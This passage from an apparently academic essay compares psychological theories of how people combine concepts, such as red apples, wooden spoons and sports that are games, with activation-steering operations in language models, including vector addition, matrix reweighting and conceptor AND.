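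The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70 over the ten concepts, and 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases. Tomatoes scored 6.40 as vegetables and 8.50 as red vegetables, while the score for vegetables with no red fell from 6.31 to 0.86. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", but 11 of the 15 fruits had ratings below 2 for these phrases, so there was little variation to predict. In two later experiments, which used only "red" and "round", the correlations for the phrases averaged 0.94 and 0.81.

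These later experiments also checked whether people judge a red fruit by its colour alone. In the experiment that included some vegetables among the fruits, ratings for "red fruit" correlated at 0.93 with ratings for "red", holding ratings for "fruit" constant. They also correlated at 0.65 with ratings for "fruit", holding ratings for "red" constant, so people evidently used the rest of the prototype as well as colour.

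The correlations slightly overstate the fit, because Smith and colleagues chose a, b, c and the increase in weight to maximise them. The best increase ranged from 2.7 times to 39 times, so the data don't determine its size. The votes, however, came from a separate group doing a different task, which is a strength of the model.

### Setting a feature and lowering its rivals

With the values in the order red, green, brown, the colour votes of "apple" form the vector (25, 5, 0), and "red" turns it into (30, 0, 0). A single matrix does this for any noun:

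| Output | Red in | Green in | Brown in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It adds up the colour votes and puts the total under red. If "lime" starts at (0, 30, 0), it also ends at (30, 0, 0). Moving the votes is a special case of Mh + b, the general form of most steering methods. But adding a fixed vector, the most popular special case, can't produce the same results. The vector (5, −5, 0) turns "apple" into "red apple", but it moves "lime" to (5, 25, 0), which is still mostly green.

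The closest intervention sets one feature and lowers its rivals, as Deng and colleagues did when they replaced China with Nigeria. Raising the weight of colour is a separate operation because it changes how much colour counts in a later comparison, not how red the apple is. The contrast rule also differs from detecting a concept with a dot product, because the dot product with a red vector keeps rising as an object gets redder, while the contrast rule lowers the score of an object that has more red than the prototype.

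In practice, addition may still be a good approximation. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) examined embedding models, which turn a whole phrase into one vector. In models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as similar to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. However, a ball has no usual colour for "red" to replace, so this example doesn't distinguish adding "red" from setting the colour to red. "Red lime" would be a better test, because limes are usually green.

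Smith and colleagues extended their model to adverbs, where the resemblance to steering is closer. "Very" multiplies the red votes in "red fruit" by a number above 1, and "slightly" multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. A steering coefficient has the same role. If "red" adds αv, then "very red" adds the same vector with a larger α. The best multiplier for "very" was 3.63 for fruits but 1.04 for vegetables, so "very red vegetable" barely differed from "red vegetable". The average correlation with ratings was at least 0.86 for "very", but for "slightly" it was only 0.74 with fruits and 0.63 with vegetables. One reason is that "slightly red" can mean either "only a little red" or "at least a little red", and a strawberry fits only the second meaning.

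In the psychological model, a larger multiplier makes the ideal fruit redder, but steering works only over a limited range. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. At a strength of 0.3, adding a concept's vector strengthened that concept in the output for 48 of the 53 in the larger of two models and 36 in the smaller. In tests on pairs of broader and narrower concepts, the broader concept's vector no longer moved that concept in the intended direction at strengths of 1.3 or more. At 1.3, 94% of the words in the output were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". The multiplier therefore matches "very" only while the altered activation stays close enough to normal for later layers to process it properly.

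### Adjective-noun phrases inside language models

None of this shows that a language model sets colour features when it reads "red apple". A first step is to check whether its activations contain the information that a correct combination would provide. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, looked for this information in twelve models and compared it with the models' answers. They tested a basic version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger version from each of four families (Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2). All are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

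The researchers used three tests:

- **AddOne** asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
- **PLANE** asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
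- **COMPCOMB** has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which of the last two is closer in meaning to "coat".

PLANE bears most directly on selective modification. If "small" set an animal's size to a fixed value, a small elephant would be a small animal. The adjective has to change size relative to what is normal for the noun. Smith and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with an object halfway between a ball and a block. It seems a better example of a round block than of a round ball, because it is round for a block. They suggested leaving some of the votes where they were, so that a typical round block isn't perfectly round. That would put the operation between adding and setting, but they didn't test it.

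The models' answers were erratic. On AddOne, the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a weighted F1 score of 78 out of 100, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. COMPCOMB accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%. Dhar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations for AddOne and PLANE. These did better than chance in every model family, usually best in the middle layers, and their performance varied much less between versions. On COMPCOMB, direct comparisons of the activations also gave above-chance results. The researchers conclude that the models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use this information in their answers.

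That conclusion may be too generous. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if half of the correct answers were yes. Three different models also got the same score on AddOne, 78.49. These scores may reflect how the models respond to the prompt more than how they understand the phrases. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of their success.

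Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so a mechanistic match has yet to be shown. Researchers could look for one in the updates that each layer adds. If a language model changes colours as the psychological model predicts, the updates at "lime" in "red lime" would subtract a lot of green as well as add red. In "red ball", there would be little to subtract. A language model that merely added a red vector would make the same change in both phrases.

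### Wooden spoons and grey clouds

The word "selective" in the psychological model's name refers to its assumption that an adjective like "red" changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, showed that this is often wrong. They chose 20 nouns and gave each of them two pairs of opposing adjectives, such as small or large and wooden or metal for "spoon". Twelve students then rated how typical small and large spoons were of three concepts:

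| Item | As a spoon | As a wooden spoon | As a metal spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spoon | 7.58 | 2.33 | 7.75 |
| Large spoon | 5.42 | 7.25 | 4.67 |

If "wooden" changed only the material, people would still rate small spoons as more typical than large ones, because the votes for size would be the same. Raising the weight of material wouldn't change this order, since it would affect small and large spoons equally. But people know that wooden spoons are mostly for cooking, so they expect them to be large. Nineteen of the 20 nouns had a reversal of this kind. Medin and Shoben also derived six predictions from the model about the order of the ratings for each noun. People's ratings violated these predictions 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had picked adjectives they expected to be correlated, so these figures don't measure how often adjectives in general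 have such side effects.

Smith and colleagues replied that people already know wooden spoons, and may remember them instead of combining "wooden" with "spoon". They also suggested that people might change the named attribute first, then adjust others in a slower step that draws on general knowledge. The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the model a theory of the first step only. Predicting the final rating for any phrase where the properties are correlated would then require another theory as well.

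Correlations that depend on the noun are harder to account for. Medin and Shoben asked 46 students which two of three phrases were most similar. For hair, 73% chose white and grey over grey and black, but for clouds, 57% chose grey and black. Grey and white hair are both signs of age, while grey and black clouds are both signs of rain. For 13 of the 16 sets of adjectives, the students' choices shifted by at least 20 percentage points between nouns. No fixed set of distances between white, grey and black can reproduce the reversal between hair and clouds, whether the distances come from votes or from vectors.

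An adjective can change even properties that have no obvious link to it. Jönsson and Hampton, in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, confirmed an earlier finding that people think "Chinese apples are sweet" is less likely to be true than "Apples are sweet". On the selective model, the two sentences should be equally likely. The size of the effect depended on how typical the modifier was.

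### Side effects of steering

Steering also has side effects, some of which resemble people's associations. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites and compared the directions inside Gemma 3 models. Across pairs of scales in the 12-billion-parameter version, the cosine similarity between the two directions had a 0.76 correlation with the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales. Pushing a word along one direction also changed the model's judgments of that word on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. In the researchers' example, making "winter" more beautiful also makes it kinder.

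That experiment altered the fixed vectors that a model assigns to words before its first layer. Using 360 words and 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found the same pattern in activations from later layers in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They added a direction only at the positions of the word being rated, then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Since they didn't alter the position where the model gave its answer, the change could affect its answer only through the word's representation. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion-parameter one.

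Some of this follows from the geometry alone. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 3 units along one also adds 1.5 units along the other. The match between the cosines and human associations, however, is an empirical finding. Researchers can make the directions more independent by transforming the space, a step called whitening. When Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation between the word vectors and people's ratings fell by about 20%. Making edits more selective may therefore make the representation less human-like.

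This partial behavioural match doesn't yet cover the wooden spoons. The cosine between two fixed directions is the same for every noun, but people's associations can reverse from one noun to the next. Medin and Shoben point out that larger size often goes with a longer life, except in dogs, where it goes with a shorter one. Later layers could adjust for the noun, because they process the altered activation together with the rest of the sentence. But both steering studies averaged the side effects over all their words, which would hide any differences between nouns.

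Cosine similarity also predicts side effects poorly when researchers steer broader behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and conciseness, and had another language model grade the output for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested had a significant side effect. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative they tried explained 23%. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports closer links for simpler concepts, where the effect of steering one concept on another correlated with the distance between them at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes.

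Cosine similarity does badly partly because side effects can depend on which behaviour the researcher steers. In the smallest model that Ong and colleagues tested, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. People's judgments can also depend on the direction of the comparison, though Medin and Shoben found few clear cases. In the largest, students rated brown grass 6.61 as an example of short grass, but rated short grass only 3.83 as an example of brown grass. Medin and Shoben suggest that people reason about causes, since whatever turns grass brown probably also keeps it short, while short grass may have been mown.

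## Alike in size or alike in kind: changing which features count

An adjective such as "red" changes the description of one concept, whereas a task can change how much each property counts when people compare things, without changing any concept's description. *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control*, by Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues, gives the example of a piano. When you are helping a friend move house, the piano belongs with the couch because both are too heavy to carry alone, but at a jam session it belongs with the guitar.

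### Attention as a set of weights

The standard formula for this comes from the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It treats each item as a point in a space, and gives each dimension a weight that depends on how much attention people pay to it. In the simplest version, the distance between items x and y is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

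and their similarity is e^(−cd), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The weights add up to 1, so paying more attention to one dimension takes attention away from the others. They resemble the diagnosticity weights in "red apple", except that the task sets them.

Giallanza and colleagues ask, for example, whether an apple or a golf ball is more like a softball. If the first dimension is size and the second is kind, the softball might be at (10, 0), the apple at (8, 6) and the golf ball at (4, 0). The apple then differs from the softball by 2 in size and 6 in kind, while the golf ball differs by 6 in size and 0 in kind.

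| Weights (size, kind) | Distance to apple | Distance to golf ball | Chance of choosing apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 88% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 2% |

The last column assumes that c is 1 and that people choose each option in proportion to its similarity. The nearest neighbour changes from the apple to the golf ball, although the coordinates stay the same.

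In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky built a single space for 16 stimuli from the mistakes people made when identifying them. He then used that space to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate, and a key reason was that he let the attention weights differ between tasks.

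### People and steered models on the same task

Giallanza and colleagues tested people on 46 roughly round objects, 25 man-made and 21 fruits or vegetables. The two groups covered a similar range of sizes. In each trial, a participant saw the name of one object and chose which of two others was more like it. After exclusions, 36 people judged similarity in size and another 36 judged which was "a more similar kind of thing", with nearly 3,600 judgments for each question. The researchers turned each set of judgments into a two-dimensional map that places objects close together if people often chose them as similar.

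Each map also contained information about the dimension the question didn't mention. An object's position along the map's main axis correlated with its actual size at 0.95 in the size map and still at 0.6 in the kind map. A classifier that used the same axis to separate man-made objects from plants scored 0.96 on the kind map and 0.76 on the size map, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So people seem to weight the two dimensions more like 0.8 and 0.2 than 1 and 0. Some of the overlap could also come from the objects, since their sizes were only roughly balanced.

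Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, gave the same 46 objects to three language models: the versions of Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. Their human data apparently come from the earlier experiment, since they describe no new participants. They tried four ways of making a model judge by size or by kind:

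- They named the dimension in the prompt, or showed the model examples with answers that followed it.
- They took the model's whole activation at the end of a prompt with examples, and put it in place of the activation at the end of a prompt without any. Researchers call this activation a task vector.
- They subtracted the activation after kind examples from the activation after size examples, or the reverse, and added the difference.
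- They found the sparse-autoencoder feature that was most active on the examples, and added its vector multiplied by 50. They couldn't do this for the larger Gemma because no suitable autoencoder was available.

For each method, the researchers made a map from about 2,400 of the model's choices. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes alignment, and computed

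R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances that remain) / (sum of squares in the human map).

A perfect fit scores 1. The measure is generous to the models because it ignores any difference that shifting, rotating or rescaling can remove.

Prompting did best on both accuracy and fit to the human maps, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues found when they steered models towards single concepts. Some methods were as accurate as people, but the fit to the human maps was poor, especially for size. Without steering, the models judged by kind. When a prompt asked the smaller Gemma only which item was "most similar", its accuracy was far above chance if the researchers scored the answers by kind (a regression coefficient of 4.16), but not if they scored by size (0.05). *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports a similar bias, in which people matched "cat" with "meow" and language models matched it with "rat",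 but cautions that it has too few examples for a firm conclusion.

A model can judge size accurately and still fit the human map poorly, because people don't ignore kind completely when they judge size. A model that judged size perfectly would produce a map with no trace of kind, unlike the human map. This may explain part of the poor fit for size, but it can't explain why the models had trouble judging by size.

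The comparison with prompting may also be unfair to the difference vectors. According to the appendix, the prompts for the vector methods listed the items but contained no instruction. A task vector can supply the missing instruction because it carries all the task information the model has extracted from the examples, including the requirement to pick one of two items. Size examples and kind examples share that requirement, so subtracting one activation from the other largely removes it. The difference vector is then used to steer a model that lacks this information. The formula in the appendix also subtracts single activations, which would make the vectors noisier than averages over hundreds of prompts. A fairer test would add an averaged vector to a prompt that asks for the most similar item, and would use newer models, since all three tested are small by current standards.

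### Adding a constant and multiplying by a matrix

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that adding a vector can do the work of attention. If an experimenter adds the same v to the activations of two items, the difference between them is

(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y.

The distance between them therefore stays the same at that layer, whatever v is. Adding (5, 0) makes the softball, the apple and the golf ball all bigger, but the golf ball is still 6 units from the softball.

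Multiplying by a matrix M changes the difference x − y to M(x − y). If M has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it moves the softball to (8, 0), the apple to (6.4, 1.2) and the golf ball to (3.2, 0). The unweighted distances from the softball are now 2.8 and 4.8, as in the first row of the table. Attention weights are an exact formal match for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a special case of Mh + b. Adding b doesn't change the distances.

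This argument applies to distances but not to cosine similarity, which depends on where the origin is. In the example, the softball's cosine similarity is 1 with the golf ball and 0.8 with the apple. Adding (0, 10) to all three changes these values to 0.92 and 0.95. That vector points along the kind dimension, so someone who added it to emphasise kind would instead make the softball more similar to the apple than to the golf ball.

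*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about whole groups of activations. Suppose that two contexts produce two bell-shaped clouds of activations, with means m₁ and m₂. The map that turns the first cloud into the second with the least movement is

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁),

where the matrix A adjusts the spread. If both clouds have the same spread in every direction, A is the identity matrix and the map just adds m₂ − m₁, as difference-of-means steering does. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If a question about size doubled the spread of the items along the size dimension, A would be 2, and adding a vector would miss the change that matters.

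Reweighting helps predict human judgments. *Context Matters* (2019) projected word vectors onto 12 features relevant to a context such as nature or transportation, and fitted a weight to each feature. The resulting similarities correlated with people's ratings at up to 0.75 for nature and 0.78 for transportation.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, did something similar with image models. They trained a small network to turn a context image c into a matrix A_c, and measured the similarity of images x and y as xᵀA_c y. In one trial, the context image was a deer, and people had to pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. They picked the canoe. Without the context matrix, the model picked the dog, because it grouped the canoe and the cart as vehicles, but with the matrix it picked the canoe too. Over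 all trials, using context improved accuracy by up to 15%.

The match with human attention isn't exact. Born and colleagues point out that their matrix can stretch any direction in the space, whereas people's attention is restricted to predetermined axes. Both studies fitted their weights to human judgments, so they are good evidence that reweighting describes what people do, but they don't show that a model reweights dimensions by itself.

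### What later layers can do with an added vector

The argument about distances doesn't directly explain the results of Studdiford and colleagues, because they added their vectors only at the last position, where the model was about to answer. This left the activations at the three items' positions unchanged, so the vectors could only affect how later layers used the information about those items, much as a function vector specifies which relation later layers should apply.

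Even a constant added to every item can change the distances between items in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. The network that Giallanza and colleagues use to model human judgments adds a task signal to an item signal and passes the total, z, through logistic units, whose output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This function is steep near z = 0 and almost flat far from it. If a golf ball and a softball give a size unit inputs of −5 and −3, its outputs are 0.007 and 0.047. If the task signal adds 4 to both inputs, the outputs become 0.27 and 0.73, and the difference between them is about eleven times larger. A task signal that moves size units onto the steep part of the curve and keeps kind units on the flat part will therefore act like a change in attention weights.

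After training on people's lists of the properties of 350 things, the network stretched the relevant dimensions. Across 36 tasks, distances in the layer that receives the task signal had an average correlation of 0.52 with distances based only on the relevant properties, compared with 0.38 for the layer that doesn't receive the signal. As with people, some information about kind remained when the task was to judge size, and vice versa. The network also stretched animals and musical instruments in somewhat different directions when it judged size, because large animals tend to be dangerous and large instruments tend to belong in orchestras. The generalized context model can't represent this difference with a single weight for size.

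Language models also have nonlinear layers, so adding a vector at the items' positions could make later layers amplify differences in size. But the effect depends on the trained weights and may not be the one the researcher wants. The original differences in kind also remain in the residual stream unless a later update cancels them.

Adding a large size vector could even make a model pay less attention to size. Most current language models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. Adding (100, 0) to the softball and the golf ball moves them to (110, 0) and (104, 0), and rescaling both to length 1 puts them at the same point, (1, 0). Their difference in size disappears, while the apple still differs from them in kind.

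### How a prompt moves concepts

Prompting worked best, and Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured what a prompt does to a concept's activation. Their paper, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, covers 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activation for each of about 1,000 words after a neutral phrase, "Thinking of the following concept", and again after phrases that drew attention to one aspect, such as the word's category or its sensory properties. The displacement is the second activation minus the first. If context simply added a vector, every word would have the same displacement.

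The displacements differed a lot, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance among them. Displacements of concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction than those of abstract words, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less. Still, the displacements pointed partly the same way. Judging from the spread that Hu and colleagues report, they were typically about 38° to 50° from the average direction, compared with about 90° for random directions. This probably explains why adding an average vector often has roughly the intended effect. But moving all words in the same way can't change which words are close together, so any such change must come from how individual displacements differ from the average.

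*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that this part matters. Steering worked better on every measure of success the more closely the individual activation differences aligned with the steering vector.

The displacements come from the models' own processing, with no intervention, so they are mechanistic evidence against the idea that context only adds a constant. They don't yet show that context reweights dimensions. If it did so with a matrix M, the displacement of a word with activation h would be

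Mh − h = (M − I)h,

and researchers could predict it from the word's starting position. They could estimate M from some of the 46 round objects, using prompts about size and about kind, and test it on the rest. A mechanistic match would require M to stretch size differences after a question about size, and the model's answers to change when researchers undo that stretching.

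## Sports which are games: joining two concepts with "and"

In "red apple", one concept modifies the other, while in "a sport which is a game" the two concepts seem to have equal status. Under the logical rule for "and", the second phrase covers whatever belongs to both categories, but people systematically break this rule. An activation operation that works like human conjunction should break it in the same way.

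### Fuzzy sets and pet fish

Many everyday categories have borderline members, so a rule for "and" has to work with degrees. In fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, each item has a degree of membership between 0 (clearly out) and 1 (clearly in). Of the two best-known rules for "A and B", one takes the lower of the two memberships and the other multiplies them. If chess has a membership of 0.9 in games and 0.4 in sports, the first rule gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.36. Under either rule, membership in "A and B" is never higher than membership in A or in B, just as in ordinary logic "p and q" can't be true if p is false.

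Osherson and Smith's pet fish is a problem for both rules, because a guppy seems a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson describe a second argument, which also rules out every other formula of this type. Its example, which resembles the object halfway between a ball and a block, is a shape that is equally good as a circle or a square. This shape makes a much better round square than a round circle. A formula that used only the shape's scores for "round" and for "circle" or "square" would have the same inputs in both cases, so it couldn't give different outputs.

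The guppy effect occurs when people rate an item as more typical of a conjunction than of either part. Guppies turned out to be a poor example, because people didn't rate guppies or goldfish as more typical of pet fish than of fish. But *Conceptual combination* (Hampton, 2014) points out that the same research found the effect for many other items.

Osherson and Smith concluded that typicality and membership need separate theories. How typical a guppy is of pet fish depends on what people know about pets and fish, but membership should follow logic, so a guppy is a pet fish only if it is both a pet and a fish. If they are right, the guppy example doesn't contradict the logical rule, because it concerns only typicality. The psychologist James Hampton therefore asked people about membership.

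### Hampton's experiments

Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes a 1988 experiment in which 36 people judged whether each of 43 recreational activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, the same people judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They sometimes included an activity in the conjunction after excluding it from one of the two categories, which psychologists call overextension. This happened 25% of the time for activities they had called games but not sports, and 54% of the time for those they had called sports but not games.

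People changing their minds over the four weeks could explain some of these answers, but they would then also have rejected many activities they had earlier placed in both categories, and they did so only 11% of the time. A further experiment added items so that about half the correct answers would be yes instead of a quarter. This did not change overextension of the original items, so a general tendency to say yes is not a good explanation.

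Hampton also tested six pairs of categories, including tools and weapons, machines and vehicles, and pets and birds. People rated each item from −3 to +3, using positive numbers if it belonged to the category, negative numbers if it didn't, and zero if it was on the borderline. *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* reports that an item's average ratings for the two categories predicted its average rating for the conjunction with a multiple correlation of about 0.97, which means they accounted for about 94% of the variation between items.

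The formula that fitted best contained the product of the two ratings, but with a different scale from the fuzzy-set product. An item on the borderline of both categories was also on the borderline of the conjunction, whereas multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25. Items clearly outside one category stayed outside the conjunction. Hampton suggests that a geometric mean, the square root of the product, may be the best simple approximation. With 0.9 for games and 0.4 for sports, it gives

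√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

If 0.5 is the borderline, chess would count as a sport which is a game but not as a sport. These numbers are invented, but Hampton and Jönsson also use chess to illustrate how odd such a pair of judgments sounds.

The correlation of 0.97 is impressive, but much of it probably comes from easy items that clearly belong to both categories or to neither. Each average came from only ten people, as Hampton points out, so the figures for individual borderline items are imprecise. The geometric mean also leaves out an effect of word order. People gave more weight to the category in the relative clause, so "tools which are weapons" and "weapons which are tools" didn't cover quite the same things. In many pairs, one category counted for more than the other regardless of order.

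### Why people overextend

Hampton's explanation, the composite prototype model, is that people merge the two descriptions and compare an item with the result, rather than checking the two categories separately. Suppose that sports have three typical properties (exercise, training and physical skill), games have three others (rules, competition and fun), and an item needs two of the three to belong to either category. Chess has all three game properties but only one sport property, training, so it is a game but not a sport. If people pool the six properties and keep the same two-thirds standard, an item needs four of the six to be a sport which is a game, and chess has four.

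In this example, an excess of one set of properties makes up for a shortage of the other. Hampton tested such compensation with a figure halfway between a capital A and a capital H. When people had to choose, about half said it was an H. People were more likely to call it a "red H" when it was bright red than when it was a pale, purplish red, although everyone agreed that both versions were red. The brighter colour made up for the badly formed letter. A rule that uses only degrees of membership can't explain this, because both versions are fully red and equally good as an H.

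In the full model, a property's importance in the combined concept starts as the average of its importance in the two parts. People then drop properties with very low importance and keep any that are essential to either part. When properties conflict, people usually drop one of them. They may also add properties from general knowledge, such as pet fish living in tanks.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked this last step in 1996. They argued that concepts must be compositional, since otherwise people couldn't understand an unlimited number of new phrases. But how well a goldfish fits the prototype of "pet fish" doesn't depend in any systematic way on how well it fits the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". They concluded that prototypes don't compose, so concepts can't be prototypes.

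Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes don't compose in this strict sense. They propose a weaker principle, that the content of a phrase depends on its parts, the way they combine, and general knowledge. They argue that this principle is enough to explain how people understand new phrases, because the rule for merging prototypes can be applied to its own results. Someone who can form "sports which are games" can then form "sports which are games and hobbies".

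Their account also has to explain why it sounds wrong to call chess a sport which is a game but not a sport. They suggest that people can combine prototypes either by merging them or by keeping them separate and requiring an item to fit both. People can do the second from the form of a sentence alone. For example, people who are told that something is "a flug which is also a loki" will agree that it is a flug without knowing what either word means. When people judge real examples, they tend to merge the prototypes instead.

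I think this is a good answer to the claim that concepts can't be prototypes, because people can understand new phrases without strict compositionality. But the theory can now explain both logical and illogical answers, so to make predictions it has to specify when people merge concepts and when they don't. Hampton and Jönsson do make one such prediction, that overextension requires both categories to be vague. A bald bachelor must be a bachelor, for example, because "bachelor" has a definition, so a married man doesn't qualify however bald he is.

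### Averages, conceptors and projections

The simplest activation operation for "and" is to average two concept vectors. It is also the closest in form to the first step of Hampton's model. If p and q are lists of property weights for sports and games, pooling them with average importance gives (p + q)/2, and the score of an item x is

((p + q)/2)·x = (p·x + q·x)/2,

the average of its two separate scores. For 0.9 and 0.4 this is 0.65, so averaging vectors produces overextension. But it produces too much of it, since an item with a perfect score for games and zero for sports would still come out at 0.5. People firmly exclude such items, which is why Hampton's model needs its later steps.

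Conceptors offer an operation that researchers actually call AND. Herbert Jaeger developed them to control recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied them to steering. The researcher first records activations x₁, …, x_N for a concept. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

(1/N) × the sum of ‖xᵢ − Cxᵢ‖² + α⁻²‖C‖².

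The first term is small if C leaves the recorded activations nearly unchanged. The second is small if the entries of C are small. The number α, called the aperture, sets the balance between them. The solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where R is the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how large the activations are in each direction and how their entries vary together. Along each main axis of the recorded activations, C multiplies a new activation by

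σ/(σ + α⁻²),

where σ is the average squared size of the recorded activations along that axis. If α is 1, an axis with σ = 9 gets a strength of 0.9, and one with σ = 2/3 gets 0.4. An ordinary projection allows only strengths of 0 and 1, so a conceptor is a soft projection. To steer a model, the researcher replaces h with βCh, where β sets the overall size.

For two conceptors with the same aperture, AND is

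A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

When A and B share an axis, with strengths a and b, the strength of the result along it is

1/(1/a + 1/b − 1).

For 0.9 and 0.4, this is 1/(1.11 + 2.5 − 1), or about 0.38. That is lower than both values, while their geometric mean, 0.6, lies between them. The comparison assumes that a strength along an axis can stand for a degree of membership, but the theory of conceptors does not require this assumption.

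| Rule | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conceptor AND | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the geometric mean has all three properties that Hampton found: it allows overextension, keeps double borderline cases on the borderline, and excludes clear non-members. Conceptor AND cannot produce overextension on a shared axis. Since 1/b is at least 1, the denominator is at least 1/a, so the result is at most a, and by the same argument at most b. The formula also equals ab/(a + b − ab), known in fuzzy logic as the Hamacher product, so conceptor AND formally matches an existing rule, though not one that people follow.

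Little changes if the axes stand for properties instead of degrees of membership. Suppose the property "exercise" has a strength of 0.9 for sports and 0.1 for games. Its strength for "sports which are games" is 0.5 under averaging but about 0.1 under conceptor AND. An item needs the properties of both categories to belong to both, so Hampton's model starts by collecting all the properties of either part. Conceptor AND instead mostly keeps the directions that the two parts share.

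Conceptor OR, which merges the data behind two conceptors, also differs from what people do with "or". If two conceptors have strengths a and b on a shared axis, OR adds the odds a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b), so the result is never weaker than either one. Hampton found that 90% of one group called a refrigerator a house furnishing and 70% of another called it furniture, but only 58% of a third said it was one or the other. With the first two percentages as strengths, conceptor OR gives 92%. People erred in the opposite direction for mushrooms, which nobody called a fruit and 50% called a vegetable, but 90% called "a fruit or a vegetable". Conceptor OR gives 50% for mushrooms.

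Quantum models of concepts come closer to the human pattern. They borrow the mathematics of quantum probability without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. In a simple version, sports and games are vectors a and b of length 1, at right angles to each other. For a particular item, such as chess, P is a projection onto a subspace that stands for the answer "yes, it belongs". The item's membership in sports is the squared length of Pa, and its membership in games is the squared length of Pb. The combined concept is (a + b)/√2, which gives a membership of

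½‖Pa‖² + ½‖Pb‖² + Pa·Pb.

The first two terms add up to the average of the separate memberships, and the last is called the interference term. For 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.65, and an interference term of −0.05 gives Hampton's 0.6. The interference term can be anything from about −0.24 to 0.24, so the formula allows any membership between about 0.41 and 0.89. If the term is chosen after seeing the ratings, the formula can describe overextension but doesn't predict it.

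Hampton raises a related objection to a quantum model that Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo fitted to his data. He asks for closer links between the model's parameters and measurable facts about the concepts, such as their properties. He also objects that they treat typicality and membership as a single quantity and fit a precise model to averages from ten people. Still, he is friendly to the approach and sees no difficulty in combining it with his own.

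Applied to activations, the quantum formula adds two vectors and takes the squared length of the sum's projection onto a subspace. A researcher could calculate the interference term from a model's activations for "sport", "game" and "chess" before looking at any human ratings. That would meet Hampton's objection, because the term would no longer be adjusted to fit the ratings.

### What happens when researchers combine steering vectors

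In practice, researchers usually combine steering vectors by adding them:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

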